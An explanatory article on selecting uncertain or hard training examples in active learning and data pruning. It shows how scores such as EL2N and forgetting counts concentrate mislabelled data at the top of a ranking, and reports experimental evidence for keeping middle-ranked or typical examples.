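# Training classifiers only on the most uncertain or unusual examples: sensitivity to label noise, and the case for mixing in typical data

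## What does it mean to train on uncertain or unusual examples, and why is it done?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or news headlines into those about bonds and those about anything else. Developers usually build one by collecting examples, labeling each with its category, and running a training procedure that adjusts the program, or model, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The result depends heavily on which examples are used. The obvious choice is to pick them at random, but many machine learning methods instead score the available examples, train on the ones that a model is uncertain about or that are hard or unusual for it, and leave out most of the rest.

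One reason to select training examples is that labelling can take a lot of time and expertise. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that labelling the individual sounds in one minute of speech can take nearly seven hours, and that marking genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires someone with a doctorate. In active learning, a model chooses which examples from an unlabelled pool people label next, within a labelling budget. The other reason is to reduce computation. When a large dataset is already labelled, data pruning selects a subset of it to train on. The keep fraction is the share that remains, so a 90% pruning rate means a keep fraction of 10%. In both settings, the fair comparison is with a random baseline, a model trained on a randomly drawn set of the same size.

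### A classifier on a sheet of paper

Suppose each example consists of two measurements, so it can be plotted as a point. Settles samples 400 such points, 200 from each of two classes. The classes form round clouds centred two units to the left and right of the middle of the plot, each with a standard deviation of one unit. A simple classifier for these points is a straight line, called the decision boundary, that separates the points assigned to one class from those assigned to the other.

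The model also gives each point a predicted probability for each class. The two probabilities are equal on the boundary and move towards 0 and 1 with distance from it. For these two clouds, the ideal rule gives a point x units to the right of the midline a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) of belonging to the right-hand class. This is 50% on the midline, 73% a quarter of a unit to the right, and 99.97% at the centre of the right-hand cloud.

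Training moves the line to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities get further from the labels. In the standard account, given in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the goal is a low average loss over everything the data source could produce. Nobody can compute that average, so training minimises the average loss over the training set instead, usually assuming that the examples are independent draws from the same source. Selecting examples by difficulty deliberately gives up that assumption, so the average loss over the selected set no longer estimates the average loss over the source. People select examples this way in the hope that the gain outweighs this drawback.

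In Settles's drawing, a line fitted to 30 randomly chosen points classifies 70% of the remaining points correctly, while a line fitted to 30 points chosen for their closeness to the current boundary classifies 90% correctly. The drawing is more an illustration than a measurement, because the best possible line for these points gets about 98%, and a line fitted to 30 random points would usually come much closer to that than 70%.

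### How to score an example

Some scores need only the model's predicted probabilities. The margin is the gap between the two most probable classes, p₁ − p₂, and a small margin means an uncertain example. Entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, both measures select the example whose probabilities are nearest one half, but with three they can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 give a margin of zero and an entropy of 0.78, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a margin of 0.10 and an entropy of 1.09, so margin selects the first example and entropy the second.

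Other scores also need the label. One is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced another, EL2N, which is the length of the error vector. This vector is the list of predicted probabilities, pₖ, minus the label, yₖ, written as a list with a 1 for the given class and 0 for every other. Its length is the square root of the sum of squares, √Σ(pₖ − yₖ)². Paul and colleagues average this over ten training runs, measuring it a few passes through the data into each. The table shows the calculation for a single run with two classes, A and B.

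| Predicted probabilities (A, B) | Given label | Margin | Entropy | Loss | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | A | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | B | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The second row could be an ordinary member of class A mislabelled as B. Margin and entropy rank it as low as its correctly labelled counterpart, while loss and EL2N rank it above both points near the boundary.

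EL2N approximates the gradient norm, which measures how much an example changes the model's parameters in one training step. Paul and colleagues prove that removing an example from a step changes the model's progress on any other example by at most a constant times that norm. An example with a small norm therefore has little effect at that step, but a large norm doesn't guarantee a large effect, because large changes from different examples can cancel out.

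Another family of scores tracks how the model does on each example during training, which makes many passes, called epochs, over the whole dataset. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count forgetting events, when the model gets an example right at one check and wrong at the next. A record of wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right contains two. When ranking examples, they give an infinite count to any that the model never gets right, which puts those examples at the top.

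*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) records the probability that a model assigns to an example's given label after each of E training epochs, then computes the mean, μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ, and the standard deviation, σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²). A typical example might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 over four epochs, which give a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Most examples in the datasets the paper maps look like this. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 give a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the paper calls examples with a high standard deviation "ambiguous". Probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 give a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the paper calls examples like this, which the model consistently gets wrong, "hard-to-learn". It calls the mean "confidence", which can mislead because it refers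 to confidence in the given label, and is low when the model is sure of another class.

Which examples count as hard depends on the score. *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) weights examples by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean probability the model has given the correct label during training. The weight peaks at μ = 0.5, and an example with a mean of 0.05 gets the same weight as one with a mean of 0.95. Ranking by loss would put the first among the hardest examples and the second among the easiest.

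### Before the label or after it

Active learning can use only the scores that need no label. The standard method, uncertainty sampling, goes back to *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). The procedure starts by applying a rough initial classifier to every unlabelled example. It then picks a small batch of examples with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, a person labels them, and a new classifier is trained on everything labelled so far. This repeats for as long as the person is willing to continue. IEEE's *Active learning* page still describes uncertainty sampling as the default strategy and the baseline for new methods.

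Lewis and Gale saw uncertainty sampling as a substitute for training on misclassified examples. Without labels, nobody knows which examples the classifier gets wrong, so its uncertainty is used as a guess. Data pruning doesn't need this guess because the examples are already labeled. Scores such as loss, EL2N and forgetting counts all measure disagreement between the model's predictions and those labels.

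Active learning chooses examples before they are labeled, so a wrong label cannot cause an example to be chosen. The error comes later, when a person labels the example. Data pruning uses the existing label to score each example, as the second row of the table shows, so a wrong label can affect which examples are kept.

### Uncertain and unusual are different things

An uncertain example lies near the decision boundary, while an unusual example is unlike most of the data. An example can be either one without the other, though people often group them because both seem like cases the model hasn't learned yet.

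On the sheet of paper, the strip between the two clouds holds points from both classes. In a dataset whose clouds overlap more, that strip may be crowded, so its points are uncertain but common. A point two units to the right of the middle and nine units up has no other points near it, but the ideal rule depends only on horizontal position, so it assigns the point to the right-hand class with 99.97% probability. Uncertainty sampling would never select this unusual point. Image classifiers make the same kind of confident guess. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a network that gives 87.63% probability to "stone wall" for a picture of something else.

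A point can also be both uncertain and unusual. Settles draws one that lies exactly on the decision boundary and far from every other point. Uncertainty sampling picks it first, though its label would reveal little about the rest of the data. A slightly less uncertain point in a crowded region would be more useful to label.

There are several kinds of unusual examples. Some are rare but valid, such as the only picture of a certain breed of dog in a dataset. Some are impossible for the model to learn because the picture is too blurred or the text leaves out necessary information. Others are errors. Toneva and colleagues found that the images their model forgot most often showed objects with uncommon features or in confusing settings, such as a truck against a brown background. The images it never forgot included ones like a plane in a clear sky.

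"Hard example" serves from here on as the umbrella term for whatever scores high on a measure of difficulty, whatever the cause.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and wrong labels

A classifier can predict a probability of one half either because the example is ambiguous or because the model has not learned enough to classify it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while nothing can settle the toss before the coin lands. Uncertainty from ambiguity, which can't be reduced, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which can be, is called epistemic.

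Active learning looks for examples the model is uncertain about because it has seen too little data, since new labels can reduce that uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling with a single model also selects ambiguous examples, because both kinds produce probabilities near one half. A point midway between two overlapping classes stays at 50% however many labels one collects. Whether ambiguity is irreducible also depends on which features are measured, since a third measurement might separate classes that overlap on the first two. Researchers disagree about how well the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in practice, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the subject, cites recent work that casts doubt on whether they separate cleanly in large models.

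Ambiguity can also affect label quality. The simplest model of labelling mistakes is uniform label noise, in which every example has the same chance of a wrong label. Experimenters like it because it is easy to create. Toneva and colleagues, for example, changed a random 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Human mistakes are probably closer to difficulty-dependent label noise, in which wrong labels are more likely on examples near the boundary, because people find those examples hard too. Suppose an annotator mislabels 30% of the points within half a unit of the midline and 1% of all others. Only about 6% of the points in Settles's clouds lie in that strip, so the annotator's overall error rate is under 3%, and a check on a random sample would look reassuring.

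There is some evidence that people disagree more about the labels of examples a model finds hard. Swayamdipta and colleagues used the development set of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in which five people had labelled each pair. They measured how often each person agreed with the majority of the other four. Agreement was high where the model gave the chosen label a high average probability, and often low where it did not. Disagreement is not the same as error, and the dataset's makers had already dropped the pairs with no majority. But most datasets have only one person's label per example, and where five people split three to two, one person's label would match the majority only about three times in five.

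### The case for leaving typical examples out

The argument for selecting uncertain or unusual examples is that typical ones are redundant. Once a few points have shown where a cluster lies, another from its middle hardly moves the decision boundary. For logistic regression, the linear classifier that Settles uses, Chang and colleagues show that an example's effect on a training update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of its label. For inputs of the same size, an uncertain example with a predicted probability of 0.55 therefore has nine times the effect of a typical one at 0.95 (0.45 versus 0.05).

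In the best case, labeling only the most uncertain examples greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If 1,000 points lie in a row, with one class to the left of an unknown boundary and the other to the right, a label for the middle point rules out half of the possible boundaries. Labeling the middle of what remains halves them again, and ten labels find the boundary. Ten random labels would typically leave more than a hundred candidates. Lewis and Gale report a general theorem of this type by Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby. Their method labels an example only if two classifiers, drawn at random from those that fit the labels so far, disagree about it. The number of labels then grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if every example were labeled. The theorem assumes that the data contain no noise and that a perfect classifier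 exists. The ten-label search relies on the same assumption, because one wrong label sends it into the wrong half and no later step corrects the mistake.

Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on real text, using 319,463 AP newswire headlines and ten rare topics, the most common of which covered about half a percent of the headlines. For each topic, they started with three headlines known to belong to it and used uncertainty sampling to choose 996 more, four at a time. Random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same quality. For six of the ten topics, classifiers trained on these 999 headlines did better on average than classifiers trained on all 319,463.

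Lewis and Gale took that last result as a sign that their training method made poor use of large sets, probably because it let in too many words as features. Rare topics also exaggerate the advantage of uncertainty sampling. If one headline in a thousand belongs to a topic, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none, so almost any directed search will do better. The gain is useful but much more modest on an evenly balanced task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where Settles reports 81% accuracy after 30 labels with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

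Data pruning also had early successes on small, clean image datasets. In 2018 Toneva and colleagues found that 31% of the training images in CIFAR-10 never underwent a forgetting event in any of five runs. They could remove the least-forgotten 30% of the dataset with no real change in accuracy, whereas accuracy dropped quickly when they removed images at random. For MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, they could remove 80%. In 2021 Paul and colleagues trained on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores and got slightly better accuracy than with the full set.

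Pruning saves computation less directly than these figures suggest, because getting the scores requires training a model first. Toneva and colleagues used a full training run, and Paul and colleagues used the early part of ten runs. Pruning is worthwhile when later models can reuse the ranking, and there is encouraging evidence that they can. A ranking from a network that took two hours to train also worked for a larger network that took eight hours, which performed nearly at its best with 30% of the images removed.

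There is good reason to select hard examples, at least when the data is clean and pruning is moderate, but those at the very top of the ranking can be less useful than those just below them. Toneva and colleagues removed images in blocks of 5,000, from the least forgotten to the most. For most of the ranking, removing each block did more harm than removing the one before it, but near the end, removing the most forgotten images did less harm than removing those just below them. Paul and colleagues found that when they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, it was best to leave out roughly the 500 highest-scoring images, and more once they added uniform label noise. Many of the highest-scoring images were unusual examples of their class, were taken from strange angles, or had doubtful labels. The ranking therefore places errors and oddities at the same end of the list as the informative examples.

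## Why do wrong labels collect among the hardest examples?

A wrong label raises an example's difficulty score because a network first learns patterns that many examples share, such as the outline of a cat, and these patterns usually indicate the true class. Labels that contradict the patterns take longer to learn because the network has to fit them one at a time. Until it does, it confidently predicts "cat" for a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", so any score that measures the gap between prediction and label is high.

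Suppose there are ten classes and an untrained network gives each a probability of 0.1. Every example then has a loss of 2.30, whatever its label. After some training, the network gives an ordinary example's true class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The example's loss has now fallen to 0.11 if its label is right, but risen to 4.50 if its label is wrong. Its EL2N score starts at 0.95 in both cases and moves to 0.11 with the right label and 1.34 with a wrong one, close to the maximum of √2 (about 1.41).

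### Shared patterns before individual labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. When the inputs or labels were random, the examples differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that easy examples are easy because they fit patterns that other examples share, and the network learns those patterns first.

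Correct labels dominate the start of training because they outnumber the wrong ones. In each training step, an example's effect on the network's parameters depends on its error. The errors all begin at about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority moves the network towards the true classes. The errors on correctly labelled examples then shrink while those on mislabelled examples grow, until the wrong labels dominate the updates and the network memorises them. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that this happens even to a linear classifier on two clouds of points in many dimensions. They also trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it had memorised their wrong labels.

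*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) contains a sharper result for a two-layer network trained on simplified data, where one part of each input carries the class and the other is random. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every example to its true class, even when the label is wrong. With the loss used in the paper, no mislabelled example then has a lower loss than any correctly labelled one. The proof requires far more input dimensions than examples, and fewer than half of the labels in each class can be wrong.

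Networks usually fit right labels before wrong ones, but the order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong answers mixed in, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Every update in these experiments used the whole training set, whereas the pruning experiments described here update on small batches. This exception is a good reason to measure where the wrong labels fall in a ranking before relying on the usual order.

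### Early evidence from pruning

Paul and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N score and slid a window of 20,000 images, 40% of the dataset, along the ranking, training a new network at each position. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards the hardest images, but fell once it included the last 500 or so. They also ran the test after shuffling the labels of a random 10% of the images, which should make about 4,500 labels wrong, because one shuffled label in ten is correct by chance. With this added noise, the best window stopped further from the hard end. The images with corrupted labels tended to score higher than the others, and higher than they had before the shuffle.

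With the original labels, leaving out the hardest images helped when Paul and colleagues kept 40% of the dataset, but not when they kept half. A few hundred errors and oddities apparently do little harm in a set of 25,000, though the last images added still helped less than earlier ones. They suggest using a validation set to choose both ends of the window, since nobody knows in advance how many of the hardest images are bad.

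Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with text in *BERT on a Data Diet*. They took BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on AG News, a set of news items labelled by topic, and on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody had added noise to either dataset, but the examples with the highest EL2N scores included obvious labelling errors. A news item about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a football practice was labelled "Business", and one about the kidnapping of a CNN producer was labelled "Sports". Both scored 1.413, almost the maximum. In MNLI, one of the highest-scoring pairs was labelled as if "you were very fortunate" implied "You were very unfortunate".

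Fayyaz and colleagues found that on MNLI, training on the highest-scoring examples worked worse than training on random ones when they kept less than 60% of the data. Removing a few of the top examples helped. When they took the top 70% and then dropped the highest-scoring 4% of the dataset, training on the remaining 66% gave better accuracy than training on all the data. On AG News, the highest-scoring examples beat random ones even in small subsets, and dropping the very top matched the full dataset's accuracy but did not exceed it. The two datasets may differ in how many bad labels they contain, but the experiment did not measure this.

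The score also has to be computed at the right point in training. If wrong labels stand out because they contradict patterns the network has learned, an untrained network should not help find them or rank examples generally. Paul and colleagues at first reported that gradient norms computed before any training could guide pruning, but a software bug had caused this result, and they corrected the paper. With BERT on MNLI, selecting examples by scores from the first steps of training gave a very unbalanced mix of classes and could do worse than random selection. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained for one full epoch before computing scores.

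### How pruning concentrates errors

The harm depends heavily on how much of the dataset is kept. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset of 50,000 examples are wrong, or 5,000 labels. A random quarter of the dataset has 12,500 examples, of which about 1,250 are mislabeled. But if the mislabeled examples all rank as the most difficult, the hardest quarter contains all 5,000. Its contamination, the fraction of its labels that are wrong, is then 5,000/12,500, or 40%, four times that of the full dataset.

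At worst, the share of wrong labels among the kept examples is the overall error rate divided by the fraction of examples kept, up to 100%. With the same 5,000 errors, that share is 20% if half the examples are kept. If only a tenth are kept, every label in the training set could be wrong.

Real rankings are less extreme. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, prove how bad a ranking has to be before it selects more errors than chance would. They use a standard measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrongly labelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 when every wrong label outranks every right one. A high AUROC is useful for finding label errors but harmful when training on the top of the ranking.

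The proof works by counting pairs of a wrong label and a right one, of which the example has 5,000 × 45,000 = 225 million. If the kept quarter is no more contaminated than a random quarter, it contains at least 11,250 right labels, and at least 3,750 wrong labels lie outside it. Everything in the kept quarter ranks above everything outside, so the right label ranks higher in at least 11,250 × 3,750 pairs, or about 42 million. That is 18.75% of all pairs, so the AUROC is at most 0.8125. Any score with an AUROC above 0.8125 therefore selects a quarter that is more contaminated than a random one.

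For a keep fraction of a, the same count gives a threshold of 1 − a(1 − a). The error rate cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether 1% or 40% of the labels are wrong. It is lowest, at 0.75, for a keep fraction of one half, and rises to 0.91 for a tenth. If the AUROC is below a(1 − a), which is 0.1875 for a quarter, the selection is guaranteed to be no more contaminated than a random one. Between the two thresholds, the AUROC alone is not enough to determine whether the selection is more contaminated than a random one.

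The theorem also bounds the share of wrong labels in the selection. In the example, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that between about 30% and 40% of the kept labels are wrong. The theorem does not predict accuracy, which depends on how those wrong labels affect the network's training.

Horváth and colleagues measured these quantities on CIFAR-10 after making 25% of the labels wrong. The AUROC was 0.93 for the loss of a single small network and 0.98 for the average loss rank over three networks, both far above the threshold. In a test with 10% noise, increasing the number of networks averaged to as many as 32 raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. Paul and colleagues recommend averaging because it makes a difficulty ranking more reliable, but when some labels are wrong, it also places the mislabeled examples at the top more reliably.

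In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the AUROC has to be estimated. One method is to treat a label as wrong if all three networks give it a probability below one half. In the test with 25% noise, this method flagged 23% of the images. 88% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the method caught 80% of all the wrong labels. That was accurate enough to show that the loss-based scores were above the threshold.

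### What happens to accuracy

Horváth and colleagues tested how this affects a trained classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They added wrong labels in two ways. The first was uniform label noise. For the second, they trained a small network on the original labels and mislabeled the images with the largest gradient norms. This "high-gradient" noise is an extreme form of difficulty-dependent noise, deliberately chosen to be a bad case for pruning. They then trained three small networks on the corrupted data and computed the scores from them after 20 epochs.

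A larger network trained on the selected quarter for four times the usual number of epochs, to match the number of training steps on the full dataset. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. Each figure comes from three runs, except the CIFAR-10 random baselines with no added noise and with 25% noise, which had seven runs each.

| Quarter used for training | No added noise | 10% uniform | 10% high-gradient | 25% high-gradient |
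|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 87.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10, highest EL2N | 83.6 | 27.5 | 46.3 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 63.1 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-100, highest EL2N | 30.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 1.5 |

With 25% high-gradient noise, about 87% of the labels in the quarter of CIFAR-10 selected by EL2N were wrong, and the network did no better than random guessing. The differences are far larger than the variation between runs, which was at most a few percentage points.

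Wrong labels explain only part of the gap, because EL2N also did worse than random selection when Horváth and colleagues added no noise. Choosing a quarter of the data for its difficulty can leave large parts of the data uncovered, even if every label is right. Poor coverage accounts for little of the gap on CIFAR-10, which was 4 points without noise and 54 points with 10% uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, the gap was already 32 points without noise and grew to 47 with it, so wrong labels added to a problem the selection already had.

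At a 10% noise rate on CIFAR-10, uniform noise did more damage than high-gradient noise, which was meant to be the worse case. A finding by Freese and Theunissen (2026) in *Data Pruning* may explain why. They compared difficulty rankings before and after corrupting labels and found that images that had ranked among the hardest tended to rank as somewhat easier once their labels were wrong. A network has no firm prediction for an ambiguous image, so a wrong label contradicts it less. Uniform noise mostly affects typical images, where the contradiction is greatest.

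Freese and Theunissen also ran their own pruning test, with 30% random wrong labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the examples with the lowest EL2N scores or forgetting counts first, but initially rose when they removed the highest-scoring examples first. For EL2N on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reversed ranking came close to an ideal one that removed every wrong label before any right one, which is strong evidence that the wrong labels were concentrated among the highest-scoring examples.

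The evidence on forgetting counts is mixed. They failed in Freese and Theunissen's test. In Horváth and colleagues' test, they roughly matched random selection on CIFAR-10 with 10% uniform noise and beat it on CIFAR-100 with 25% high-gradient noise, with 61.9% accuracy against 51.5%. How the ranking treats examples that the network never gets right could matter here, because they rank as hardest only if they are given an infinite count, as they were in Freese and Theunissen's test.

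### Folding the ranking in half

If mislabelled examples rank at the top because every network has a high loss on them, keeping only the middle of the ranking should remove them. Horváth and colleagues propose two scores that do roughly this. Each of three small networks ranks all the examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The first score, rank variance, is the variance of an example's three ranks. It is high when the ranks differ widely, as they often do near the decision boundary. The second, total rank variance, is m(1 − m), where m is the mean of the three ranks. It is highest at m = 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends.

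| Example | Three ranks | Mean rank | Rank variance | Total rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for every network | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Near the boundary | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Hard for every network | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Hard for two of the three | 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10 with 25% high-gradient noise, the quarter of examples with the highest mean ranks was 87% contaminated, and training on it gave 9.0% accuracy. The folded score uses the same mean ranks, but the quarter it selected was 4% contaminated and gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a random quarter. On CIFAR-100, folding the score raised accuracy from 1.1% to 61.6%.

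Most of folding's gain on noisy data must come from removing wrong labels, although folding also removes very hard examples with correct labels. Without added noise, folding raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.8% to 86.4%, which shows how much dropping those correctly labeled examples could contribute. That gain is about 8 points, compared with 77 points when noise was added. Without noise, folding was also slightly worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 (86.4% against 87.8%), though slightly better on CIFAR-100.

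Rank variance was a worse pruning rule than the folded score. On CIFAR-10 with 25% high-gradient noise, it reached 81.9% accuracy, and 7% of the quarter of the data it selected was mislabelled. As the last row of the table shows, if one network ranks a mislabelled example as easier than the other two do, the ranks vary enough for rank variance to select it, but its mean rank is still too high for the folded score to do so. Both scores beat random selection in every setting with added noise.

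The ranks are essential because a mislabelled image's losses can vary a lot between networks that all rank it at the very top. Three networks might give it losses of 8, 10 and 12, for example. When Horváth and colleagues used the variance of the losses instead of the ranks, more than half of the selected labels were wrong.

They also tested the effect of timing by computing rank variance from eight networks at different stages of training. Of the selected labels, 3% were wrong at epoch 10, 10% at epoch 20, and 32% at epoch 100, which is worse than the 25% that random selection would give. This rise would be expected if the networks had memorised many of the wrong labels by epoch 100, so that those labels no longer stayed at the top of every ranking. However, this was a single run, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, rose again later in the run.

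The main result held when the researchers trained new scoring networks and when they changed how they chose which images to mislabel. In one variant, they mislabeled the images on which a network's predictions had fluctuated most during training. EL2N then gave 6.6%, the folded score 83.8% and random selection 71.0%. None of these tests used datasets as large as those used to train large image models.

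### Human errors and ambiguous labels

Artificial noise may be easier to detect than the mistakes people make. For CIFAR-10N, three human annotators labelled each CIFAR-10 image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that networks memorise these human errors more easily than artificial ones, because annotators tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. However, networks still seem to learn in the usual order. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), the probability of the true class usually rises fastest early in training, even for images that annotators have mislabelled.

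Horváth and colleagues tested pruning on two sets of CIFAR-10N labels. One set uses the annotators' majority vote, and 9% of its labels are wrong. The other uses a wrong label whenever any of the three annotators gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong. Before training the final networks, Horváth and colleagues recorded their predictions that EL2N would do worse than random selection and that the folded score would do better, and both predictions were correct on both sets.

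| Quarter used for training | Accuracy, 9% wrong | Contamination | Accuracy, 40% wrong | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.4% | 9% | 62.3% | 40% |
| Highest EL2N | 48.0% | 31% | 5.4% | 92% |
| Highest rank variance | 84.3% | 4% | 71.4% | 30% |
| Highest total rank variance | 86.5% | 2% | 66.8% | 34% |

Human labeling errors also collect among the examples ranked hardest. With the majority-vote labels, at most 36% of a selected quarter of the data can be mislabeled, and the quarter EL2N ranked highest came close to that limit. On the noisier set, training on the examples EL2N selected gave accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Annotators often confuse the same classes, and the network learned those confusions.

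The table also shows that wrong labels are only part of the problem. In the majority-vote set, 31% of the labels in the quarter selected by EL2N were wrong, and training on it gave 48.0% accuracy. In the noisier set, 40% of the labels in a random quarter were wrong, but training on it gave 62.3%. The random quarter probably had enough typical images with correct labels to outweigh its errors.

The noisier set was difficult for the new scores too. The folded score reduced contamination only from 40% to 34%. Rank variance did better, although it had done worse than the folded score with artificial noise. If an image misleads both people and networks, the mislabeled example may not be especially hard for any of the networks.

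The labels in Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, are more often ambiguous than plainly wrong. When Horváth and colleagues kept half the images, random selection gave 82.7%, rank variance 82.9% and the folded score 81.4%, so there was little to gain from trying to filter out errors. EL2N still scored 8.4 points below random selection. Wrong labels may have contributed, but the experiment can't show how much because nobody knows which Food-101 labels are wrong.

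### Visiting wrong labels more often

A training method can also favour hard examples without discarding any. Gradient-norm sampling draws examples in proportion to their gradient norms and weights each update inversely to compensate. An image drawn six times as often counts one sixth as much each time, so the average update stays the same. The share of draws that goes to wrong labels depends on how their average gradient norm compares with the dataset average.

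With 25% high-gradient noise on CIFAR-10, 83% of the draws went to mislabelled images and accuracy ended at 10%. With uniform noise, the method was more accurate than ordinary random sampling even though it drew wrong labels more often. At a 10% noise rate, it drew them 5.9 times as often and reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for ordinary sampling. At 25%, it drew them 2.5 times as often and reached 86.0%, compared with 77.7%. The final network reproduced fewer than 5% of the wrong labels, while the one trained with ordinary sampling reproduced more than half.

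A sampler that used rank variance drew wrong labels less often than ordinary sampling and reached 90.4% and 87.0% in the same two settings. Horváth and colleagues suggest that a network memorises a wrong label through repeated exposure, so drawing the label less often protects the network. That is hard to reconcile with the success of gradient-norm sampling, which drew wrong labels more often. Frequency of exposure alone clearly doesn't determine whether a network memorises a wrong label. Pruning is a simpler case, because it removes the typical examples and leaves the remaining errors at full weight.

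### Clean subsets that are too easy

Keeping only the examples that are easy for the network can avoid nearly all wrong labels. One measure of how easy an example is, AUM ("area under the margin"), averages the gap between the network's output for the given label and its highest output for any other class over the course of training. On CIFAR-10 with 25% high-gradient noise, only 0.1% of the labels in the quarter with the highest AUM were wrong, but accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 85.9% for the folded score. Another rule splits the losses into a low group and a high group and keeps the examples most likely to belong to the low one. Only 0.05% of the labels in the quarter it kept were wrong, but accuracy was 77.4%.

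Both rules beat the random quarter's 74.7% at that noise level, but AUM fell behind the folded score with 10% high-gradient noise (79.7% against 82.8%) and with no added noise (80.6% against 87.8%). AUM avoids errors but keeps only easy images, a trade-off that helps when errors are common. It can help a lot when errors are very common and one keeps more of the data. When 40% of the labels were wrong and Horváth and colleagues kept half the images, AUM reached 84.1%, the folded score 78.0% and random selection 65.4%. Filling half the dataset with the folded score means taking images from further towards both ends of the ranking, and the score does not distinguish the very hard images, many of them mislabelled, from the very easy ones.

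## What happens when people must label the most uncertain cases?

In active learning, annotators make labelling errors after the examples are selected, whereas in data pruning the errors are already in the dataset. If annotators err equally often on every example, a selected set has the same fraction of wrong labels, on average, as a random one. The fraction is higher only if annotators make more mistakes on the examples that the model is uncertain about.

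When people struggle with the most uncertain cases, uncertainty sampling can lead to many more labeling errors than random sampling. The annotator who mislabels 30% of the points near the midline and 1% of the rest gets about three of 100 random points wrong. In a large pool, uncertainty sampling could take all 100 points from near the midline, and about 30 would be mislabeled.

### Exposure and location

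Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, distinguishes two ways that having people label the most uncertain cases could hurt a classifier. The first, exposure, is that uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels. The second, location, is that a wrong label near the boundary does more harm than one elsewhere. More careful labelling would deal with exposure, but a strong location effect would be a reason to avoid querying examples near the boundary at all.

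It isn't clear whether a wrong label does more harm near the decision boundary or deep inside a class. An error near the boundary can shift it, and the model then selects its next examples for labeling from the wrong region. But labels near the boundary were never very reliable, and an error deep inside a class contradicts a much clearer pattern.

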